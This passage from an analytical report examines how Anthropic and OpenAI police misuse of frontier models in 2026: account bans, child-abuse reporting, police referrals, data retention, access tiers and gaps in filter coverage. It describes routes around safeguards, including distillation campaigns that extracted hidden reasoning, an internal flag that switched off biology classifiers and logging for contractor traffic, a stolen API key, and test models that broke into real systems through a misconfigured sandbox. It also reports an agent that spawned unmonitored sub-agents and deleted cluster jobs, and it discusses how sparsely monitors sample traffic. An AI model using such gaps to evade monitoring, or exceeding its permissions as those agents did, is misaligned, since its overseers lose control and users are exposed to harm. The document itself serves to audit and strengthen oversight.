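The evidence that this works is mixed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity skills, and Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards succeeded in this case, but the copying continued on other models.

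Other companies also face distillation. Google published a threat tracker on it earlier this year, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began by early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that it gave no hard evidence.

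Somebody very likely ran large extraction campaigns, since two companies independently describe similar methods in the same months. The claims about who ran them rest on internal evidence from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, and both companies name Moonshot, which is some support, but outsiders can't check either company's attributions.

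### What 11.4 million bans can tell

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the previous half-year, according to Anthropic, the figure was 1.45 million.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million | 7.9 times |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | 7.7 times |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 | 25 times |
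| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 | Almost none |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% | 3.2 times |

The 10.6% covers only the people who appealed, about 3.5% of those banned, so it isn't the share of all bans that were mistakes. These figures are approximate, since some of the decisions probably concerned appeals or bans from the previous period. The overturned bans make up 0.37% of all bans, but that isn't the error rate either, because many people who lose an account by mistake never appeal.

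The true rate depends on two numbers that Anthropic doesn't publish:

error rate = overturned bans ÷ (all bans × share of wrongly banned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, about 0.9% of bans were mistakes, or roughly 105,000 accounts. If only a tenth appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, the error rate was about 7.4%, or 840,000 accounts. Both estimates fit the published figures, assuming that Anthropic restored nobody who deserved the ban. The company could cheaply narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If 10 out of 1,000 sampled bans were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

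Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose nearly eightfold, or break them down by the rule that users broke. Mass bans of fake accounts are a more likely explanation than growth in users, because an eightfold increase in users in six months would be remarkable. The count includes people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the proxy services they use create thousands of accounts. Anthropic writes that most of the accounts in the dating app case belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which it often disrupts through its broader measures against account abuse.

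The published copying campaigns are much too small to explain the rise by themselves. The account pools whose sizes Anthropic discloses total about 12,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the bans, and some of those campaigns ran into July, after the count ended. The campaigns are evidence that the market in fake accounts is large, but they don't show how large.

The appeals don't quite fit this explanation. Appeals rose almost exactly as fast as bans, and successful appeals rose three times as fast. If nearly all of the extra ten million bans had hit throwaway accounts whose owners moved on, appeals would have risen far less than bans. Resellers may have appealed in bulk, or Anthropic may have become more generous in its reviews. But it seems quite likely that broader automated bans also caught many more real customers. A breakdown of bans by reason and account age would show which explanation is right.

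OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for bans, which would have been a useful comparison. It does list government requests for user data in the same half-year: 620 for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

### Reports of child abuse

US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports and OpenAI sent 126,597.

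These totals don't show which service has more abuse, because the companies have different numbers of users and different products. OpenAI also notes that it may send several reports about one user or image, as well as supplements to earlier reports. Comparing one company's totals over time can also mislead. Anthropic's figure for the previous half-year was 5,005, but that figure counted pieces of content instead of reports, so the two figures don't show that the problem tripled.

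Anthropic also breaks its total down by how it found the material, which is more useful. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 reports, or 84%. This method is very reliable but finds only images that investigators already know about. A classifier for new material accounted for 2,018, and 193 reports concerned other offences such as grooming. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The figures show that the classifier finds material that hash matching can't, but not how much new material it misses. Anthropic describes these checks only for its own services, so a customer who reaches Claude through another company's cloud needs to ask what runs there. Smaller developers may soon have more to work with, since OpenAI released its own detection tool in November, along with guidance for developers (*Strengthening the fight against online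 child sexual abuse*).

### When OpenAI calls the police

Reports about violence require far more judgement, because no list of known images can show what a person intends. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, connects the shooting with threats made on ChatGPT. The province and the local school board sued OpenAI in September. They allege that the company flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested the claims, and none has ever held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police.

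If the allegation is correct, the monitoring worked and the decision that followed it failed. A better classifier would not have helped.

In April, two months after the shooting, OpenAI published its rule that a risk to others must be "imminent and credible". Reviewers assess serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult ones. OpenAI describes the criteria as flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. This flexibility makes the rule more sensible but harder to check, since an outsider can't tell whether a particular decision complied with it. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because about eight months passed between the alleged flag and the attack, and a reviewer in June might reasonably have found a threat credible but not imminent.

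OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country, and no count of the referrals that led to arrests. OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases. In one, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, who held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint matters whether or not he is guilty, because a message that looks like a plan on its own can look different when read with the question that prompted it.

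A missed referral to police can lead to deaths, while a mistaken one can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel or was briefly distressed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't specified which figures it will contain. The most useful figures would be how many serious cases reviewers considered but did not refer, and how many of those users later committed violence.

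Governments have not found it easy to check either. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The company is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The attorney general has asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

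### Thirty days, zero days, or the customer's own cloud

All of this monitoring depends on keeping the text, and many businesses had paid for a service that didn't keep it. A hospital, a bank or a law firm may have legal duties that prevent it from leaving its records with another company. Under ordinary zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but usually not the prompts and answers, so it can count an account's flags but can't later read what caused them.

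From June 9, 2026, the 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Anthropic's other strongest models overrode such agreements, even for customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule made no difference to ordinary consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic deletes the business data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. It also promised not to train models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety.

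That promise depends on what counts as safety. For its threat report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report also describes conversations from people who thought they were using a Chinese model, including an engineer at a state-owned company and someone analysing camera footage of a single person. Few readers will object to investigating dangerous virus research, but monitoring on this scale also gives a private company detailed knowledge of harmless work and of people who never chose to use its service. Anthropic writes that AI providers will see things that even governments can't.

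According to The Stack, the 30-day rule put off some enterprise customers. OpenAI responded to the same worry in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic followed on September 1 with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both designs keep the text in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems can still search it for patterns.

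With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that traffic for signs of stolen passwords, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's own staff investigate. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the service entered public beta in November, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud.

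Anthropic argued in September that it wasn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it, but it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. Filters still checked these customers' individual exchanges, but Anthropic had no stored text to search for patterns across them. It may have reasonably judged that customers such as large banks were unlikely to use the models to develop weapons.

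With EFS, a customer that turns on audit logging should be able to see when the monitoring software reads its data, which is better evidence than a help page. The log doesn't show whether the software would recognise an attack.

The design should work well if the customer is honest and the problem is a stolen password, a rogue employee or a misbehaving agent. It is much weaker against a dishonest customer. The platform behind the chikungunya request had used a zero data retention service to hide its content, and its developers were building ways around Claude's filters. They would have learned from an alert what to change. Anthropic's main protection against such customers is its choice of who may use EFS.

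OpenAI's version gives the company more information. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act against the account. Its staff never see the text, even after a flag, although people do review images flagged as possible child abuse. If a vaccine laboratory triggers a severe biology alert, OpenAI has to decide from the category and severity alone or ask the laboratory to share its conversations, and a laboratory with something to hide can choose which ones to send.

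## Limits on who gets access and how much they can use

When a provider can see less of a customer's text, its safety depends more on which customers it accepts and how much each can do. These limits apply to good and bad requests alike, but they can make some misuse slower and easier to trace.

### What each limit slows

A rate limit restricts how fast an account can send requests, and a spend cap restricts how much it can spend in a month. Anthropic sets both by usage tier, according to its *Rate limits*. In November 2026, the monthly API spend caps for organisations were $500 on Start, the lowest standard tier, $1,000 on Build, and $200,000 on Scale. New organisations may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic uses to prevent fraud and abuse. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, and no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, so an attacker can't buy a large allowance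 for a new account.

| Limit | Misuse it slows most | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit and spend cap | Copying a model, spam, automated searches for jailbreaks | Many accounts, or one stolen key from a large customer |
| Sign-up and payment checks | Throwaway accounts | Resellers, stolen cards |
| Identity check | Banned users coming back | Someone else's documents |
| Regional block | Open use by companies in the blocked country | Proxies and resellers |
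| Staged release | Use by anyone outside the first group | A leaked or shared login |

The first four limits do little to stop a person with a clean record who needs only one dangerous answer. Even a cyberattack that takes hundreds of turns fits easily within an ordinary usage allowance.

Identity checks are still uncommon for ordinary users. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported in April that Claude users would face them in a "small number of cases". The user shows a government photo ID to Persona, an outside company, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists only broad triggers, such as routine integrity checks or the use of "certain capabilities", so a user who is asked for ID can't tell whether the company suspects them of anything.

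### How a cap changes a large task

Suppose someone wants a million answers from Claude Fable 5 to train another model, and each exchange uses 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At the model's launch prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, an exchange costs 5.5 cents and the whole task costs $55,000. The $500 cap on the Start tier allows about 9,090 exchanges a month. The number of accounts needed is:

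accounts = R / (c × t)

Here R is the total number of requests, c is the number each account can send in a month, and t is the number of months.

| Accounts on the Start tier | Time to collect a million answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 months, or just over nine years |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 110 | Less than a month |

The rate limit allows 100 such answers a minute, so without the spend cap one account could finish in a week. The cap greatly slows a single account, but 110 accounts at full speed would use up their monthly allowances in about an hour and a half. Halving the cap would mean the attacker needed 220 accounts, but it would not slow down someone who could get them.

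Identity checks make each account more expensive, though perhaps not by enough to deter attackers. If a verified account cost $50 on the black market, 110 of them would add 10% to the bill. Identity checks probably help more by letting the provider link accounts that share a document or a face and ban them together.

The copying campaigns in the last chapter spread their requests this way, and so did earlier ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies together made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic's regional block on China didn't prevent this. The limits may still have helped indirectly, since thousands of linked accounts give investigators more to find than one busy account would.

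An established customer's account is a much better target for a thief, because an account on the Scale tier could be used to produce the million answers in about 21 hours without reaching its monthly cap.

### Safety, cost or capacity

Anthropic gives four reasons for its API limits: preventing misuse, managing capacity, avoiding accidental overspending and sharing resources fairly. It doesn't say which reasons explain which limits. On the Start tier, for example, customers can get 100,000 output tokens a minute from the Fable 5 models and 400,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have set the Fable limit lower because Fable is more dangerous, or because it had too few chips to meet demand. On the Scale tier, the Fable limit is two fifths of the Opus limit, compared with a quarter on the Start tier. Either explanation fits this difference, since established customers are both safer and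 more valuable to Anthropic.

The error message shows which limit the customer has reached, but not why the limit is set at that level. A company can also change the purpose of a limit without changing how it looks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists smaller quotas and repeated login checks among the measures the company can take when risk increases. A user whose quota fell for that reason might assume that the service was busy.

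Regional blocks have mixed purposes too. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for barring use in China as "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

Outsiders can sometimes infer a limit's purpose from its pattern. Claude Mythos has weaker cyber safeguards than Fable, but subscribers with access to both get the same usage allowance for each. A limit designed to prevent hacking would probably differ between the two, so this one seems meant to control costs. Anthropic also allows at most 25 people per organisation in its most permissive cyber programme. That limit is almost certainly there for safety, because a 26th person would use very little computing power.

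### One model with different safeguards

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic calls them two configurations of one model. Fable has the extra filters described earlier, and Mythos has some of them removed for selected users. Anyone who gets past Fable's filters therefore has access to roughly the abilities of Mythos, and a stolen Mythos login gives access without the removed filters.

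The model's name doesn't show which safeguards are off. At launch, Anthropic gave cyber defenders Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. In its launch post, it also described a planned version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards, which it called Mythos 5 in one passage and Fable 5 in another. Anyone reporting a test result for "Mythos 5" therefore needs to specify which safeguards were on.

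Anthropic widened access in stages. Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software, began in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the first group had about 50 partners and that, by June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic delayed wider access to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June the company had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. By October, individuals could apply for access to the successor to Mythos 5.

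Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished item, such as a suggested patch, without giving users direct access to the model. The company argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. That is sensible, but a detailed list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends its scanner for code that the customer owns, but the post doesn't explain how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account.

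In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and a staged release followed in September. Outsiders can check those dates, but not whether OpenAI applied the stricter rules everywhere.

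### Trusted access in late 2026

Trusted access programmes handle dual-use requests by checking the person as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. The company now runs it as Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of its equivalent programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
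|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security work, stricter account security, a promise that staff have had background checks | Developing exploits, authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems |
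| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | All of this in more depth, together with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations and adults on paid plans | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Special cyber models, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |

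All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos, but the tier determines which requests it refuses. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and requires even Red customers to get further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals on Anthropic's strongest public model line but not on OpenAI's.

An access tier's name can suggest more freedom than the tier gives. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with its normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available to Red customers, completed 95%. Blue removes the outer filters, so nearly all the remaining refusals in this test came from the model's own training. Blue may still help a lot with ordinary defensive work, which the test didn't measure.

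Anthropic requires approved members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. These exempt organisations can work with zero data retention, so some users with the weakest filters also leave the least text to review. Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage to the physical world at every tier, and it keeps the biology safeguards on. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users, and approval doesn't include zero data retention. If a GPT-6 Cyber customer has that arrangement separately, it must set up Private Safety Processing, the system that searches text in the customer's own storage.

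### Weak points

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from users and from the models' own behaviour. Stolen credentials are one danger. Anthropic makes Defense customers replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days, though a thief could still use a stolen key for up to a week. From December 15, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys, as the two higher tiers already have. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with physical security keys, which are much harder to steal remotely.

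Anthropic's console can enforce the rule on keys by keeping a workspace inactive until it complies. Other checks rely on the customer's word. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it carries out background checks, but a dishonest or careless one could say so without having done them. Another gap is that once Anthropic approves an organisation on a Team plan for Defense Access, every user on the plan gets it, whatever their job.

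Other companies do some of the vetting. Persona checks identity documents, and a security firm that uses Claude for clients is best placed to know who those clients are. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through trusted intermediaries. This could help protect organizations that can't run the models themselves, but the intermediaries would then have to notice suspicious customers.

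The first restricted release of Mythos failed at such a point. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), members of a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, didn't yet have access. Fortune (2026) attributes the access partly to a member who was a third-party contractor, and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. No filter had to fail for this to happen. (The next chapter covers contractors' access without filters.)

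### Who gets in first

Critics object that unpublished criteria favour large and well-connected organisations, which may know whom to ask and have a public record that reviewers can check quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, guessed from early approvals that Anthropic's reviewers looked for public work tied to a known organisation, such as conference talks or credited discoveries of software flaws. A good defender who works quietly for a small hospital might have neither. But the process was quick for at least one researcher, who the newsletter says got approval about three hours after being blocked.

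These limits harm those who are left out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Early access can also help users keep access later. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a US export order led to the June suspension of both Claude models, some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. This is a poor test of Anthropic's own fairness because the suspension resulted from a government order.

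OpenAI replies that it gives priority to organisations whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and that smaller ones can benefit through intermediaries. It also opposes limiting these models to a handful of partners. A contract alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. The argument for priority is strong if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, but it doesn't justify vague criteria. OpenAI still considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large company can demonstrate far more easily.

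Anthropic has answered much of the objection by publishing its evidence requirements. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent example of its work. The top tier, Specialized Access, is less open. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members would move into it without new approval for current models, while newcomers face a review with the US government. That version also listed reasons for refusal, including working mainly for military or police customers and the risk that a government could compel access. The December version omits the list, so applicants who read only the current page may not know that these factors could count against them.

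### What each person can check

An applicant can compare the evidence a company requests with its published requirements, and the waiting time with its target. Anthropic aims to review Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though it warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer. After approval, the applicant can test what has changed by sending the same authorised request with the programme on and off. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and Anthropic usually requires an administrator to assign access, so a refusal straight after approval may only mean that nobody has turned on the applicant's access. These checks don't show whether other applicants faced the same standard, or whether the monitoring would detect an applicant who lied.

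A refused applicant can confirm the decision, any lower tier they received, and which items on the published list they had supplied. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise a reason for refusal, so an applicant for Specialized Access may not be able to tell whether the company or the government objected. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. If a second application succeeds with one extra certificate, that is some evidence that the certificate mattered, but the applicant could also have had a different reviewer.

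The public can read the rules, save dated copies and check whether promised changes, such as the December 15 deadline, appear in the documentation, but can't see who applied. If the company published counts of applications, approvals and withdrawals by tier, country and size of organisation, people could look for the bias that critics suspect, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. If small firms with the required evidence were approved much less often than large ones, the company would need to explain the difference.

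## Finding traffic that the safeguards miss

Under trusted access programmes, companies deliberately switch off filters for people they have approved. A company can also leave a filter off by mistake, on a route that nobody thought to check. Requests on that route never reach the filter, so its quality makes no difference.

Suppose c is the share of harmful requests that arrive on covered routes, and m is the share of those that the filter misses. The share that gets past is:

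(1 − c) + c × m

With 99% coverage and a filter that misses 5% of the harmful requests it checks, 5.95% of all harmful requests get past. A filter that misses 1% reduces this to 1.99%, and about half of that comes from uncovered routes. In practice the result could be far worse, because attackers look for uncovered routes. If 20% of harmful requests went through them, at least 20% would get past, however good the filter was on the other routes.

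Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from this that if someone claims to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance they used a route the classifiers didn't cover and didn't need a jailbreak.

### Eleven months without the biology filter

The comment concerns the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering events up to July 15. Most press coverage led with a change in Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

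AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the judgements in training. Anthropic gets much of this work from outside vendors, whose workers reach the models through what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

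The cause was a flag, a setting attached to a request that makes the software treat it differently. Anthropic meant this one only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". One setting therefore disabled both the filters and offline monitoring, which look like separate layers of protection. Anyone looking for the traffic later had to search the raw transcripts.

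The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors". This seems to be the first chemical and biological threat in Anthropic's February report, which concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, while others only rated a fixed set of answers. Anthropic adds in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

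An attacker with a vendor job would have faced no filter. The models could still refuse on their own, but Sharma and colleagues found that training alone stops far fewer attacks than training and filters together.

### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content. The results below are from The Next Web, except for the middle row, which is calculated from them by subtraction.

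| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

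That is probably right, since very few people want to build such weapons and fewer still would take a data-labelling job to do it. But the review is weakest for red-teaming, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic says a red-teaming job was a good way to get access, and red-teamers have an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If they had found nothing wrong in a random 30, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. A company of Anthropic's size could have read the other 348 without much effort.

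The automated step could also have missed disguised requests of the kind that Anthropic built its exchange classifier to catch, because it reviewed what people wrote. The published account doesn't give Sonnet 5's recall on this task. If the model caught 80% of real cases, it would have had a 20% chance of missing a single case, but less than a 1% chance of missing all of three unrelated cases. The review is therefore decent evidence against widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person.

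It also seems to have used a high bar. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter flagged 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, it would flag about 66,500 of 133 million exchanges. The comparison is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors don't use Claude as ordinary customers do. Still, a human probably never read most of what a live filter would have stopped.

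Mowshowitz disputes that short conversations are reassuring. Someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck at only one or two steps, so a single good answer could help them a great deal.

Nobody outside the company has published a check of any of this. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different section. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so by August.

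Anthropic concluded that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz thinks it is right to worry about this, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. When the report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

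### The correction to February's rating

The gap was open when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026. In it, the company rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers among its protections, along with "manual vetting" of users exempted from them. At the time, tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted were using its models with no biology classifier.

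In August Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It corrected its rating of the February risk to low, one step above very low, even though its review had found no clear misuse. The correction is sensible because a risk rating should reflect what could have happened as well as what did.

The February mistake is hard to catch by reading the document, because the error was in a route that the document never mentioned. Every safeguard on the list existed, so a careful reader who wrote "all recent models" in the scope field of a claim would have had no reason to doubt that scope.

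### The contractors' key

Anthropic disclosed another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be making weapons, and would worry much more about distillation.

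Ninety minutes is a fast response, but it started with the tip. The time that matters for detection is the several weeks before it, when Anthropic's own systems had not raised the alarm. (The private chat group in the last chapter also got into Mythos Preview in April with a contractor's help. The Next Web doesn't connect the two incidents.)

### How protection differs between routes

The protection depends on how a request reaches the model, though customers often speak of "Claude's filters" or "ChatGPT's filters" as if each company had one set.

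| Route | Who can send a test prompt | Known difference |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own apps | Anyone | Claude Fable 5 switches to another model, with a notice |
| Developer interface | Any developer | Fable 5 blocks unless the developer has chosen fallback; OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions doesn't run in Chat Completions |
| Cloud resellers | That cloud's customers | New filter versions can arrive later |
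| Contractors' platforms | The vendors' workers | No biology classifiers at Anthropic until April 2026 |
| Internal tools | Employees | Anthropic checks some of the traffic only by sampling |
| Exempt customers and outside testers | Those customers and testers | Some safeguards off by agreement |
| Older models | Anyone, while they remain on sale | Lighter protections on Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026 |

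Older models are easy to overlook, and they may have fewer safeguards. In February Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under a lighter set of protections because it was noticeably weaker at biology and chemistry. For that set, the report's summary lists safety training and channels for reporting flaws, but no real-time classifiers. This was reasonable if the model was too weak to help much, but a customer who tested the filter on a newer model would not have learned whether Sonnet 4 had one.

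Companies also exempt some users from safeguards deliberately. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that it gives some users models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber evaluators and some early partners also get reduced safeguards, since nobody can measure a model's hacking ability while a filter is blocking it. The same post describes three incidents, which Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems during tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. When a company removes a filter on purpose, an auditor should therefore ask what else limits the risk.

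Internal traffic described as "monitored" may only be sampled. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a system that looks for misbehaviour by its models. One monitor covers a quarter of the exchanges in which common coding tools might take an impactful action. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sample is 0.2%. At that rate, a single exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, while a behaviour that appears in 1,000 exchanges has about an 86% chance of being sampled at least once. Some employees' traffic was not monitored at all. One of these employees gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed when an agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. By the end of August,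 Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A tip exposed the stolen key, an accident exposed the unmonitored agents, and Anthropic looked into its July incidents only after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. A company that waits for such luck will find some gaps very late, so it makes sense to search for them on a schedule.

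### How to audit coverage

A coverage audit checks whether a safeguard runs everywhere it should. Outsiders can do part of it, and the rest needs access to the company's records. (The chapter on confidential review covers who could compel a company to give that access.)

The auditor first lists every route by which anyone can get an answer from a model. The team that runs the filter is a poor source for this list, because it will name only the routes it already knows. Billing records, network records and the list of active API keys are better, since even a forgotten route uses computing power. An outsider can compile a partial list from price pages, developer documentation and cloud companies' catalogues. Job adverts for people to rate a company's models suggest that a contractor route exists, but they don't show which safeguards cover it.

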